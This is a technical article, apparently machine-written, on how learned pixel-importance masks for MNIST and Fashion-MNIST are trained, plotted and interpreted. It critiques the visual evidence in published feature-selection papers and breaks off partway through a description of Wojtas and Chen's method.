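# Checking learned pixel-importance rankings by inspection when the best feature subset is unknown

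## Learned pixel rankings and why the best subset is unknown

Feature selection means choosing a subset of a machine-learning model's possible inputs on which the model still performs well. A feature is one such input, such as a patient's blood pressure, the count of a word in an email, or the brightness of one pixel in an image. People select features to make models faster and less expensive to run, to reduce the number of measurements needed, and to learn which inputs matter. Many recent methods use a neural network that learns a score for every feature while it learns its main task. The vector of scores is called a feature mask. Sorting the features by score gives an importance ranking, from which the user keeps the k highest-scoring features, called the top-k.

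It is hard to tell whether the network has chosen well. Liao, Rivoir and colleagues note in *Deep Feature Selection Using a Novel Complementary Feature Mask* (2022) that nobody can try every subset, and that for most data nobody knows the best one. When the features are pixels, a researcher can partly check the selection by laying the scores out on the pixel grid and judging by eye whether the chosen places make sense. Liao and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same two collections to display the pixels that separate a 5 from a 6 and a T-shirt from a sneaker.

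### How a network learns a mask

Most deep-learning methods of this kind, according to Liao and colleagues, share one objective:

minimise over m and Θ:  L(g(x ⊙ m), y) + λ·R(m)

Here x is one image written as a list of D numbers; a 28×28 image has D = 784. The mask m is a list of the same length, with one score per pixel. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask (1, 0, 0.5) turns the three-pixel image (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) into (0.9, 0, 0.25), which keeps the first pixel, removes the second and halves the third. The network is g, and Θ contains its trainable parameters and the weights of any sub-network that produces the mask. The correct label is y. The loss L measures how far the predictions are from the labels over the training images. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. R is a penalty on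 the mask, often one that pushes most scores towards zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

The mask needs a penalty or constraint because the network's weights can otherwise cancel its effect. Suppose the first layer multiplies pixel i by a weight w. Halving the score mᵢ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of a score means little by itself. Liao and colleagues drop R and pass the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. This fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels, so the order of the scores still depends partly on how training happens to distribute it.

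Liao and colleagues were concerned about a related problem with earlier methods. Early in training, a mask may by chance give high scores to some relevant features and some weak ones. If the loss is already small, training can settle there and never recover the relevant features that scored low. They therefore added a second, complementary mask that reverses the ranking, and a loss term that favors uncertain predictions when the reversed mask is applied to the image.

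All these methods give pixels continuous scores instead of making a yes-or-no choice, because gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, needs quantities that it can change a little at a time. After training, the user keeps k pixels and sets the others aside. A separate classifier then usually replaces g. Liao and colleagues trained random forests, extremely randomised trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the selected features alone, and used the classifiers' test accuracy (the downstream accuracy) to judge the selection.

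A global mask is a single mask applied to every image in a dataset. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) uses a mask of zeros and ones to delete the same pixels from every training image of a large image classifier, to test whether removing pixels makes it harder for an attacker to find out which images were in the training set. The paper does not claim that its way of choosing the pixels is optimal.

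A per-image mask, by contrast, depends on the image, so a 1 and an 8 can keep different pixels. Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection*, call this local selection and describe it as closely related to attribution maps, also known as saliency maps. But an attribution map is computed after training and scores the pixels of one image to explain the output of a model that received the whole image, whereas a mask of either kind changes what the network receives.

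Some methods are not clearly global or per-image. Liao and colleagues use a sub-network to score the pixels in each image of a training batch, then average the scores into one mask for the batch. Other researchers build a global ranking by averaging attribution maps. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, doubt that this works in general, because explanations of single cases often do not match what matters across the population. A pixel that is decisive for a few difficult images but irrelevant to all the others will have a low average score, even if no other pixel can replace it.

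### The size of the search

Wojtas and Chen define a candidate subset as a mask of zeros and ones with exactly s ones among d features, so the number of candidates is the binomial coefficient "d choose s". Selecting 50 of MNIST's 784 pixels, a common choice, gives about 3.5×10⁷⁹ subsets. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 10⁶³ years. Even for eight pixels, the smallest selection that Liao and colleagues tested, there are about 3.4×10¹⁸ subsets, which would take more than a century at the same rate. Actual scoring would be much slower, because scoring a subset properly means training a model on it.

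These numbers depend on what counts as a feature. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) divides each MNIST image into a 7×7 grid of four-by-four-pixel patches and treats each patch as a feature. Three patches cover 48 pixels, and there are only 18,424 ways to choose three. Someone with enough computing time could try them all and find the best three patches, but the best set of 48 individual pixels would still be unknown.

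Some problems with a huge number of candidates have shortcuts. For feature selection, the theory is discouraging even in the simplest setting, linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum of the features. Finding the fewest features that fit a target to a given accuracy is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also efficiently solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, credit that result to Natarajan and go further. They show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm succeeds in every case even when some k features reproduce the target exactly and the algorithm may use more than k features and leave some error.

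The problem is also hard for linear classifiers. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995) disproves a conjecture that an efficient algorithm could always build a linear classifier from close to the minimum number of features. In *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence*, Gao and Aragam (2025) show that a search over subsets makes the best possible use of the data in linear regression, and that no efficient algorithm can match it under standard assumptions. Wojtas and Chen describe the general problem as NP-hard and expect the nonlinearity of deep networks to make it harder.

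All of this concerns guarantees over every possible dataset. MNIST is only one dataset, and a learned mask may do very well on it, perhaps even find the best subset, but nobody would know if it had.

Practical methods therefore search a small fraction of the possible subsets. Greedy forward selection repeatedly adds the feature that improves the model most. Choosing 50 of 784 pixels this way requires training 37,975 models, so Yasuda and colleagues replace most of the training with learned scores for choosing the next feature.

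Ranking is also limited because it yields nested subsets, as Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) explain in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, so the top 10 features lie inside the top 20, and those inside the top 50. The best subsets of different sizes need not be nested. Cover gave a small example in 1974 with two noisy measurements. The first has the lower error when only one reading is allowed, but with two readings the best choice is to take the second measurement twice. Adding a feature can never raise the lowest achievable error, but Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) proved more generally, in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, that any ordering of the subsets by error that satisfies this constraint can occur, even when the measurements follow normal distributions.

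Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, proved the same for features with finitely many values, such as pixel intensities. If a method skips even one subset of size k, there is some distribution of data on which that subset is the best, by as wide a margin as one likes. They also showed that a related problem is easier. If k is not fixed and the goal is the smallest subset that loses no accuracy, removing features one by one is enough, provided the full distribution is known, every combination of feature values can occur, and there are no ties between classes. Choosing pixels for a top-50 picture is the harder problem, because k is fixed in advance.

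### Best for which model, loss and k

Which 50 pixels of MNIST are best can depend on the learning algorithm, so even with unlimited computing power, one could not find the best subset without first choosing an algorithm. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, define an optimal subset as the one that gives a particular algorithm's classifier its highest accuracy. Their example has three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations equally likely, and a label that is true when the first two features are both true or the third is. The label depends on all three features, but if the learner can only express rules of the form "this and this and this", its best rule uses the third feature alone. That rule is right 87.5% of the time, and adding either of the other features lowers its accuracy. A learner that can also express "or" is most accurate with all three. Similarly,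 the best pixels for a nearest-neighbour classifier need not be the best for a neural network.

The best subset also depends on the performance measure. Peña and Nilsson describe a feature that shifts the probability of one class between zero and one third. The other class is always more likely, so the feature never changes the predicted label and does not improve accuracy. It does improve the predicted probabilities, which makes it useful under cross-entropy. Researchers commonly train mask methods on cross-entropy but report accuracy, and the most useful pixels can differ between the two measures.

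Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke are correlated (they tend to be dark together), so one can often replace the other. Kohavi and John note that the optimal subset may therefore not be unique. Suppose each of 50 selected pixels had a different unselected neighbour that would work almost as well. Choosing one pixel from each pair would give 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) subsets with nearly the same accuracy. Two training runs could then return quite different masks without either being wrong, which complicates any measure of a ranking's stability.

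Correlation is also a problem for the top-k rule itself. If two neighbouring pixels are both informative, both may score highly, and the second then takes a place that a lower-scoring but complementary pixel could have filled. Yasuda and colleagues call what a feature adds, given those already chosen, its residual value, and point out that methods which choose the whole subset in one round can ignore it. However, only perfectly correlated variables are truly redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff show that two variables with the same signal and independent noise separate two classes better together than either does alone, by a factor of √2, because averaging reduces the noise.

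### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

MNIST dates from 1994 and contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale, of the digits 0 to 9. Its makers took the digits from a larger American collection written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The exact processing steps had been lost, so Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. According to the surviving description, the makers scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box, then placed it in a 28×28 frame by its centre of gravity, the average position of its ink. At least 384 of the 784 pixels in each image are therefore background.

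Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error that leaves the average centre of mass of MNIST digits half a pixel from the middle of the frame. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set, so position in the frame is part of what a model learns from MNIST.

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) presents a dataset designed as a harder drop-in replacement for MNIST. It has the same image size and split, and ten classes, including trousers, coats, sandals, bags and ankle boots. The conversion trims the plain background from each product photograph from the online shop Zalando, shrinks the longest side to 28 pixels, pads the shorter side and centres the result. A garment therefore reaches two opposite edges of the frame, unlike an MNIST digit.

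### Three claims that a picture may have to support

A plot of selected pixels can serve as evidence for three different claims.

*Near-optimality* means that a subset performs about as well as the best subset of its size, for a stated model and measure. Outperforming another method does not establish this. The selections of Liao and colleagues gave higher accuracy than those of an earlier method in 109 of 126 comparisons, but these results do not show how close either method came to the optimum.

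*Label information* is the claim that the pixels, taken together, help to predict the label. This is the easiest of the three to test. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) reports using a statistical measure of dependence to select 96 MNIST pixels. A standard classifier trained on only those pixels reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.980 when trained on all 784. The 96 pixels therefore carry almost everything this classifier could use, but a different set of 60 might as well.

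*Model reliance* is the claim that a particular trained model's outputs depend on the selected pixels. This claim is about the model as well as the data, and a new classifier trained on those pixels is a different model.

Even with three pixels, the pixels that carry label information, the optimal subset, and the pixels a model relies on can differ. Let A and B always be identical, let C carry different information, and let the label depend on A and C. For k = 2, the pair A and B carries label information but is not optimal. The pair B and C is optimal because B equals A, yet a model trained on all three pixels may use only A and C. Kohavi and John give the example of a feature that always equals one. It carries no information about any label, but a simple linear classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero may need it to shift its decision boundary. In that case, the feature belongs to the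 optimal subset and the model relies on it. Kohavi and John thought such cases were rare in practice.

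## Drawing the mask and the selected pixels

A picture cannot support any of these three claims if it misplaces pixels or makes tiny differences look large. A mistake in the few lines of code that plot a mask can misplace pixels, and the default settings of common plotting software can exaggerate tiny differences.

### Putting the scores back on the grid

A mask for MNIST is a list of 784 numbers, which the plotting code must split into 28 rows of 28. MNIST files list the pixels row by row, so if rows, columns and entries are all counted from zero, the row of entry i is the whole part of i/28 and the column is the remainder. Matlab instead fills a grid column by column. According to the documentation of the University of Toronto's *affNIST*, a set of distorted MNIST digits stored in the same order, Matlab users must therefore transpose the result (swap rows and columns), but Python and C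 users must not.

A transposed mask is easy to miss because a patch of pixels near the centre looks much the same after rows and columns are swapped. A simple test is to plot a list of zeros with a single 1 at entry 160. Since 160 = 5×28 + 20, the bright square should appear in row 5, column 20, towards the upper right. If it appears towards the lower left, the code has swapped rows and columns. The test pixel should lie off both diagonals so that any rotation or reflection moves it. A transpose would not move a pixel in row 5, column 5, for example, so the plot would not reveal the error.

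This tests the plotting code but not the data. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters in MNIST's format. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, its images come mirrored and rotated by 90 degrees, which together amount to a transpose. A mask trained on them is also transposed, even if the test pixel lands in the right place. Plotting a training image with the same code can reveal this problem.

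### Plotting every score with its scale

The next picture shows the whole mask beside a colour bar marked with the actual scores. By default, Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, assigns one end of the colour range to the lowest score and the other end to the highest. This is min–max scaling, which replaces each score mᵢ with

(mᵢ − min m) / (max m − min m).

Liao and colleagues scaled their published masks in this way, with blue for low values and red for high ones. Such a picture shows the order and relative spacing of the scores, but not whether the differences are large.

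The scores of a softmax mask sum to one, so a uniform mask gives each of the 784 pixels a score of 1/784, or about 0.00128. Suppose the scores after training range from 0.00127 to 0.00129. The highest is 1.6% above the lowest, but min–max scaling maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, so the picture runs from deep blue to deep red. A mask with scores from almost zero to 0.0046 could produce an identical picture, although its highest score would be 3.6 times the average.

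Liao and colleagues met nearly equal scores of this kind while designing their complementary mask, the one that reverses the ranking. The design they adopted applies the softmax to the negated values, so a pixel with ten times another's score in the main mask has a tenth of the other's score in the complementary one. They also tried (1 − m)/N. After training on MNIST, they report, the main mask had scores between about 0.01 and 0.02, and the adopted design had a similar range with clear differences between pixels. The rejected design gave scores that all stayed near 0.001. (The range of 0.01 to 0.02 can only describe the highest scores, since at most 100 pixels can reach 0.01 if the total is one.)

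The rejected formula flattens the scores because m is small compared with 1. With N = 784, main scores of 0.02 and 0.002 become 0.00125 and 0.00127, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than 2%. Min–max scaling would have hidden this because the formula is linear in m, so the scaled picture would be an exact negative of the main mask's picture, with just as much contrast. Liao and colleagues could see the problem because they plotted the raw values against a numbered axis.

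For a softmax mask, a convenient remedy is to multiply every score by 784 before plotting, so that 1 means the uniform score. The nearly flat mask then runs from 0.996 to 1.011, while scores of 0.01 to 0.02 become about 8 to 16. All the masks in a comparison should also share the same fixed colour limits. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, point out that attribution maps plotted separately all reach the same darkest shade, and so seem equally important even if their magnitudes differ drastically. Their paper uses one limit for a whole set of maps. A shared limit makes sense only for scores in the same units, so a plot of ranks is safer for masks from different methods.

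Outliers cause the opposite problem. If one pixel scores 0.2 and all the others score below 0.002, the others share the bottom 1% of the colour range and, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns, look about equally important. Tětková and colleagues therefore set the limit at the 99th percentile, as does *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019). On a 784-pixel mask, this gives the top eight pixels the same colour, so the caption should state the limit.

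The choice of colours can add patterns that are not in the data. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, warns that many colour maps have flat stretches, which can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range, and sudden changes, which look like edges in the data. The distortion from rainbow colours can exceed 7% of the displayed variation, according to *The misuse of colour in science communication*. On a mask, a false edge can look like a boundary between important and unimportant pixels. Replotting the mask in grey is a quick check, because an edge that comes only from the colours will disappear. The best colour map also depends on the data. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, ranked colour maps by how well they separate values, and the ranking changed substantially when most values fell within a narrow range, as they do in a mask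 with many scores near zero.

It is less clear how much this affects people's judgements. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, gave 455 people heatmaps in three colour maps, none of them a rainbow, and reported similar task performance across the three. But average accuracy was 51%, close to guessing, so any effect of colour would have been hard to detect. Colour does affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which some readers may use to judge a mask. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), the answers of every model tested on 64 chest X-rays varied with the colour map, even though the prompts included instructions to ignore it.

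Software may also smooth a 28×28 image when enlarging it, blending neighbouring pixels so that scattered ones become soft patches that can resemble pen strokes. This erases differences between neighbours, such as those Liao and colleagues reported seeing in their masks. Blurred edges between squares are a sign of smoothing. The "nearest" interpolation setting, used in SciPy's *Common Errors*, draws each score as a plain square.

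### Plotting the top-k pixels for several k

A top-k picture colours the selected pixels and leaves the others blank. Liao and colleagues drew it only for k = 50, although they measured accuracy with selections of about 8 to 78 pixels. A single k can mislead because the shape of the selection depends on where the ranking is cut. A selection that spreads evenly over the digit area at k = 50 may sit in one corner of it at k = 10. At k = 400, the selected pixels can fill the whole 20×20 box that holds a digit, so rankings that differ greatly near the top can produce almost the same picture. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, thought that a single k might not be enough to compare methods, and tested selections of 5 to 300 pixels on MNIST. A row of pictures for k = 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 lets readers compare methods by eye at several selection sizes.

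Since every selected pixel has the same colour, a top-k picture does not show the ranking within the set. Two masks could rank the same 50 pixels in opposite orders and give identical pictures. Numerical comparisons of top-k sets also ignore this order. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes rankings that have the same top 600 features in completely different orders, yet receive a perfect score.

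Shading the selected pixels by rank shows their order as well as their positions. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* shades its 96 MNIST pixels by order of selection, with the earliest brightest. The method first takes the pixel with the strongest dependence on the label, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes most given those already chosen, so a dim pixel may be very informative alone but largely duplicate a bright one. In a picture of a learned mask, the shading would follow the scores.

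The cut-off can also make a negligible difference look decisive. The 784 scores in the nearly flat mask described above span only 0.00002, so neighbours in the ranking differ on average by about 0.002% of a typical score. The 50th pixel would still appear in full colour while the 51st would be blank.

When scores tie exactly, the selection among them is arbitrary. If a penalty has pushed all but 60 scores to zero and the user asks for 100 pixels, the software must choose the last 40 from the 724 pixels that score zero. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.topk*, a common function for this step, the choice among tied elements may vary from one call to the next.

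Plotting all the scores in descending order, with a line at k, shows near-ties. A steep drop at the line means the cut-off separates clearly different scores, while a flat stretch means many other pixels could have taken the last places. On the pixel grid, a third colour can mark all pixels, selected or not, with scores within a stated distance of the cut-off, such as 5%.

### Laying the pixels over images

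Laying the selected pixels over images shows where they fall on a digit or a garment. A class mean, the average of all training images with one label, is a good first background because it doesn't require choosing an example. Atashgahi and colleagues plotted the ten MNIST class means above the same means restricted to 50 selected pixels. But a mean can hide variation within the class, as when upright and slanted 1s average to a blur that looks like neither.

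Individual images are therefore needed too, but someone could pick the examples on which the selection looks best. A reader cannot detect this from the picture alone, so the caption should describe how the images were chosen. Liao and colleagues drew theirs at random from the ten classes. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* shows the first eight training images. This fixed rule also prevents picking, but those eight include two 1s and no 6, 7 or 8. Drawing the same number of images at random from every class, with a stated random seed, prevents picking and represents every digit equally.

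Both papers show only the selected pixels of each image. On a black background, a selected pixel without ink looks the same as an unselected one, although the lack of ink may help to identify the digit. The recognisable shape also comes from the image rather than the mask, since a global mask is the same for every digit. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* similarly argues against multiplying attribution maps by the input because this artificially enhances the picture.

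Thin coloured outlines around the selected pixels, drawn over the complete grey image, keep the selection distinct from the image. A semi-transparent layer of rainbow colours works less well. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that the colours of such a layer can interfere with those of the image, and that unimportant regions stay visible and can attract attention.

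### Repeating the training

Each picture so far could come from a single training run, and another random seed might give a different mask. Liao and colleagues averaged their accuracy figures over five seeds but show one mask per dataset, without stating its seed. The length of training also matters. Atashgahi and colleagues scored each MNIST pixel by the total size of the weights leaving its input neuron and plotted the scores at several points in training. The pattern was random at first, but after ten epochs (passes through the training data) the central pixels' scores had risen.

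A selection-frequency map shows how the selected pixels vary across many training runs by colouring each pixel according to the share of runs in which it ranked in the top k. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, made these maps for networks that distinguish 7s from 8s. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 250 images of each digit, added random noise and trained the network again. They printed the maps beside the average training image. Three related methods had median accuracies above 91% and often selected the relevant pixels, but one also selected irrelevant pixels much more often than the other two, a difference that readers could not see from the accuracies alone.

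Luo and Halabi changed the training images as well as repeating the fit, so their maps combine two sources of variation. Isolating the effect of the seed requires keeping the images fixed. The caption should state whether the images, the seed or both changed between runs, and how many runs there were. With five runs, a pixel that has an even chance of selection in each run has about a 3% chance of being selected in all five, so about three out of 100 such pixels would look perfectly stable. With 100 runs, the standard error of such a pixel's selection frequency is five percentage points.

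For k = 50, random selection would give every pixel an expected frequency of 50/784, or 6.4%, while a perfectly stable ranking would give 50 pixels a frequency of 100% and the rest zero. Averaging the masks and drawing the top 50 pixels of the average would hide how often each pixel was selected. A pixel that scores 0.02 in one run and almost nothing in four others averages about 0.004, so it ranks above a pixel that scores 0.003 in every run.

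A pixel in an important part of the image can still have a low selection frequency. If two neighbouring pixels are interchangeable, each may be selected in only half of the runs, even though every run selects one of them. A second map can test for this by showing how often each 2×2 block contains at least one selected pixel.

Repeated runs also give a better definition of a near-tie than a fixed 5%. Let pixels i and j have mean scores μᵢ > μⱼ and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ² across runs. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove that if the scores are independent and

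σᵢ² + σⱼ² ≤ ε(μᵢ − μⱼ)²,

then i outranks j with probability at least 1 − ε. If both scores have standard deviation s, a 95% guarantee requires a gap of 6.3s. The result holds for any distribution and is therefore cautious: for normally distributed scores, 2.3s is enough.

Guaranteeing a whole top-50 set is much harder, because each of the 50 pixels must outrank each of the other 734, and the possible errors add up over these 36,700 pairs. If every pair had the same gap, the formula would require it to exceed 1,200s. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers sharper tests, one for the top-k set and another for its order. These tests assume independent, normally distributed scores. Softmax scores are not independent, since they must sum to one, and interchangeable neighbours may gain at each other's expense. For a learned mask, these formulas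 are therefore better suited to deciding which pixels to mark as near-ties than to certifying the whole set.

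## What published pictures have been taken to show

Authors have based quite strong conclusions on small pictures of selected MNIST pixels. Yasuda and colleagues list five papers from 2019 to 2021 that printed such pictures, and added their own in 2022. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* did the same in 2026. Most of these papers also report accuracies, which often support the conclusion better than the picture does.

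### Pixels in the middle of the frame

Liao and colleagues found that most of their top 50 MNIST pixels lay near the centre of the frame, which they considered reasonable because most digits lie there. On Fashion-MNIST the selected pixels were spread more evenly, which they attributed to the objects being larger.

Both readings are reasonable, and the two pictures together are stronger evidence than either alone. A method that favoured the centre whatever the data would not have produced two different patterns, so the masks depend on the images. The difference doesn't show that they depend on the labels, though. A rule that ignored the labels and picked the pixels whose brightness varies most could produce the same contrast, because MNIST digits leave a wide black margin and garments often do not.

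QuickSelection, a method Atashgahi and colleagues published in 2020, uses no labels. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, here from a noisy copy. The network has few connections, and after each pass through the data the algorithm removes the weakest ones and adds the same number at random. Atashgahi and colleagues note that the scores of the central pixels rise, which matches the data, where most digits appear in the middle.

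The network was trained only to redraw the images, so its selection of central pixels cannot show that it had found what separates a 4 from a 9. Border pixels are almost always black, so the network can redraw them without using them as input. A tree-based classifier trained on the 50 selected pixels reached 93.5% to 93.8% accuracy, and this result, rather than the picture, shows that the pixels carry plenty of information about the label.

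A later method, NeuroFS, does use labels. In *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks*, Atashgahi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gradually disconnect pixels from a classifier during training, but some can return. Their heat maps for k = 50 show the active pixels at several epochs. The removed pixels lie mostly towards the edges, and the paper concludes that NeuroFS can determine the most important region "accurately".

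With the published settings, NeuroFS must cut the active pixels from 784 to just over 200 by about two-thirds of the way through training, whatever the data, so the only finding in the heat maps is where the surviving pixels are. Their location supports the modest conclusion that NeuroFS tends to discard pixels at the image's margin. Showing that it selects pixels "accurately" would require an independent record of which region matters most, and MNIST has none.

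The same paper has better evidence on whether the preference for certain pixels recurs across runs. Atashgahi and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and measured how much their connections differed. The hidden layers remained very different, while the input layers became fairly similar. This suggests that the preference is not an accident of one run, which heat maps from a single run could not show.

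Sokar, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?*, use heat maps to argue that their method, WAST, detects the informative features quickly. WAST is another autoencoder that needs no labels. It moves connections towards pixels with large weights and pixels whose reconstruction most affects the error. After one epoch, its connections had gathered in the centre of the image, while QuickSelection's took longer to do so.

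The argument is partly circular because the caption has already described the informative pixels as the ones in the middle. WAST also has more chances to adjust during the first epoch, because it rearranges its connections after every batch of images, whereas QuickSelection does so only once per epoch. An appendix examines more frequent rearrangement in QuickSelection. Sokar and colleagues give firmer support for the claim about speed elsewhere in the paper, where they plot test accuracy over the first ten epochs. On MNIST, WAST was 3.6 percentage points ahead of the Concrete Autoencoder, which overtook it only with longer training.

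### Recognisable digits

Liao and colleagues observe that a reader can still recognise the digits from the 50 selected pixels, and infer that the selection preserves the critical structure of the data. For Fashion-MNIST, they say the selection keeps most of the critical and discriminative pixels of clothes, shoes and bags. Atashgahi and colleagues show the average image of each class restricted to 50 pixels. These images resemble the digits, which they take as a sign that QuickSelection finds the most relevant features for every class.

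But the shape comes from the image rather than the mask, and a reader who sees the complete digit just above the reduced one knows what to look for. A fair test of recognition would hide the complete digit.

Recognising a digit is a different task from telling digits apart. If the only task is to separate 3s from 8s, the most useful pixels may be a few on the left, where an 8 has ink and a 3 usually has none. A 3 reduced to those pixels would be an almost empty square, so an excellent selection could produce an unrecognisable picture.

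Pixels chosen without any training can also give a recognisable picture. For example, every third pixel in every third row of the central 20×20 square forms a 7×7 grid of 49 pixels, from which a reader could probably make out many digits, as in a very coarse photograph. A recognisable picture therefore shows that the pixels cover the digit fairly well, but not that a learned ranking was needed to find them.

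One advantage of the QuickSelection pictures is that they show the selection after 1, 10 and 100 epochs, so readers can compare a trained ranking with a barely trained one. The paper reports that the reduced digits come to look more like the real ones during training. But accuracy was 93.8% after 10 epochs and 93.5% after 100, a difference well within the variation between runs, so any improvement in the pictures over those last 90 epochs came without a measurable gain in accuracy.

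### Scattered pixels and redundancy

Yasuda and colleagues call their pictures a "basic sanity check" and suggest judging redundancy informally by how much the selected pixels cluster, since neighbouring pixels tend to duplicate each other. They say their own method, Sequential Attention, selects a highly diverse set of pixels because it is adaptive, meaning that each pixel it adds depends on those already chosen.

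Liao and colleagues report that their method did not select redundant neighbours, because neighbouring pixels received notably different scores. They infer that training can automatically lower the scores of some redundant features. This does not follow, because neighbours would also differ notably if every pixel had an independent random score. The observation would support the inference only if neighbours differed more than chance would predict, or if the lower-scoring neighbour added little once its partner was in the set.

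The check relies less on visual judgment if we count touching pairs, which are pairs of selected pixels that share an edge. The most compact arrangement of 50 pixels, a 7×7 block with one extra pixel attached, has 85 touching pairs. Fifty pixels chosen at random from the central 20×20 square have about 12 on average, and 50 from the whole frame have about six. A count near 85 is a clear warning. Pixels with a count of 12 may look like several small clumps, but random selection from the central square produces about the same count.

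A low count does not rule out redundancy, because distant pixels can also duplicate each other. The two sleeves of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST are nearly mirror images, so a pixel on the left sleeve may carry almost the same information about the label as its counterpart on the right, more than a dozen columns away. A high count isn't always a fault, because averaging two neighbours reduces noise, and a pair that straddles the edge of a stroke can locate that edge more precisely than one pixel could. Clumping is a reason to retrain without some of the pixels and see whether accuracy falls. Scatter gives no such reason, but it doesn't show that the ranking is good, since randomly chosen pixels are scattered too.

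Yasuda and colleagues' explanation for the scatter is also doubtful. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), one of the rival methods they tested, is adaptive too, since at each step it adds the feature most strongly related to the remaining error. They prove that in linear regression OMP selects the same features as Sequential LASSO, apart from ties, and that a simplified form of Sequential Attention is equivalent to both. On MNIST, with neural networks, Sequential LASSO chose pixels very similar to those of Sequential Attention, and they treat this as agreement with the theory. OMP did not produce a "competitive" set, and they treat this as a sign that it extends poorly from linear models to deep networks. They may well be right, but then adaptivity alone cannot explain why the other two methods did well.

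### The same pictures beside their accuracies

The word "competitive" describes performance, which Yasuda and colleagues measured separately. They selected 50 MNIST pixels with each of six methods, trained a network with one hidden layer of 67 units on each selection, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Pixels given to the network | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
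| 50 from Sequential LASSO | 0.959 | 410 |
| 50 from Sequential Attention | 0.956 | 440 |
| All 784 | 0.953 | 470 |
| 50 from Feature Mask | 0.944 | 560 |
| 50 from Group LASSO | 0.937 | 630 |
| 50 from OMP | 0.912 | 880 |
| 50 from the Concrete Autoencoder | 0.909 | 910 |

Feature Mask is the 2021 method that Liao and colleagues later compared with their own. Group LASSO penalises all the weights leaving a pixel as one group, so whole pixels drop out. The Concrete Autoencoder learns to choose k pixels from which it can reconstruct the image.

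The last selection in the table led to more than twice as many errors as the first, but it is unclear whether a reader would have seen this in the pictures. The paper's remarks on them single out OMP, although the Concrete Autoencoder did slightly worse and the gap between the two is smaller than the variation between runs. The accuracies may well have guided these remarks. The paper also sets no standard that a picture must meet. It says that central regions of MNIST are more informative than edges and that clustering suggests redundancy, but not how many edge pixels or how much clustering would count as a failure.

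Two selections of 50 pixels scored higher than all 784 pixels, but this doesn't show that the other 734 are harmful or that these selections are close to the best possible. Extra pixels can make learning harder for a particular network and training procedure, but they can't raise the lowest achievable error. In the tests of NeuroFS, a support vector machine, a standard non-neural classifier, reached 97.92% on all the pixels, so 0.953 is well below what the full images allow.

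Changing the evaluation can even reverse the order of the methods. The Concrete Autoencoder came last of six in this table, with 90.9%. When Atashgahi and colleagues tested it on MNIST with an ensemble of 50 randomised trees, it came first with 95.4%, ahead of QuickSelection. It also came first when Sokar and colleagues used a support vector machine, with 96.2% against 95.3% for WAST and 94.1% for QuickSelection. The three groups may also have trained it differently, so the selected pixels may differ. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone looking at a picture of the method's pixels, because the picture shows neither the classifier nor the details of training.

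### One clear map and two unclear ones

Wojtas and Chen claim the most from a picture, because they use it to judge rival methods. They chose images of 3s and 8s because these digits are hard to tell apart, and used 11,982 for training and 1,984 for testing. All the neural networks they compared were fully connected. They avoided convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels together, so that the network's design would not make it easier to pick out important areas.

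The method trains two networks in turn. The first, the operator, classifies digits from many different subsets of 85 pixels. The second, the selector, receives only the mask showing which pixels were used and learns to predict how large the operator's error will be. The selector's gradients indicate which pixels would reduce the error most, and the algorithm tries subsets containing those pixels, along with random variations. At the end, the selector's gradients rank the 85 chosen pixels.

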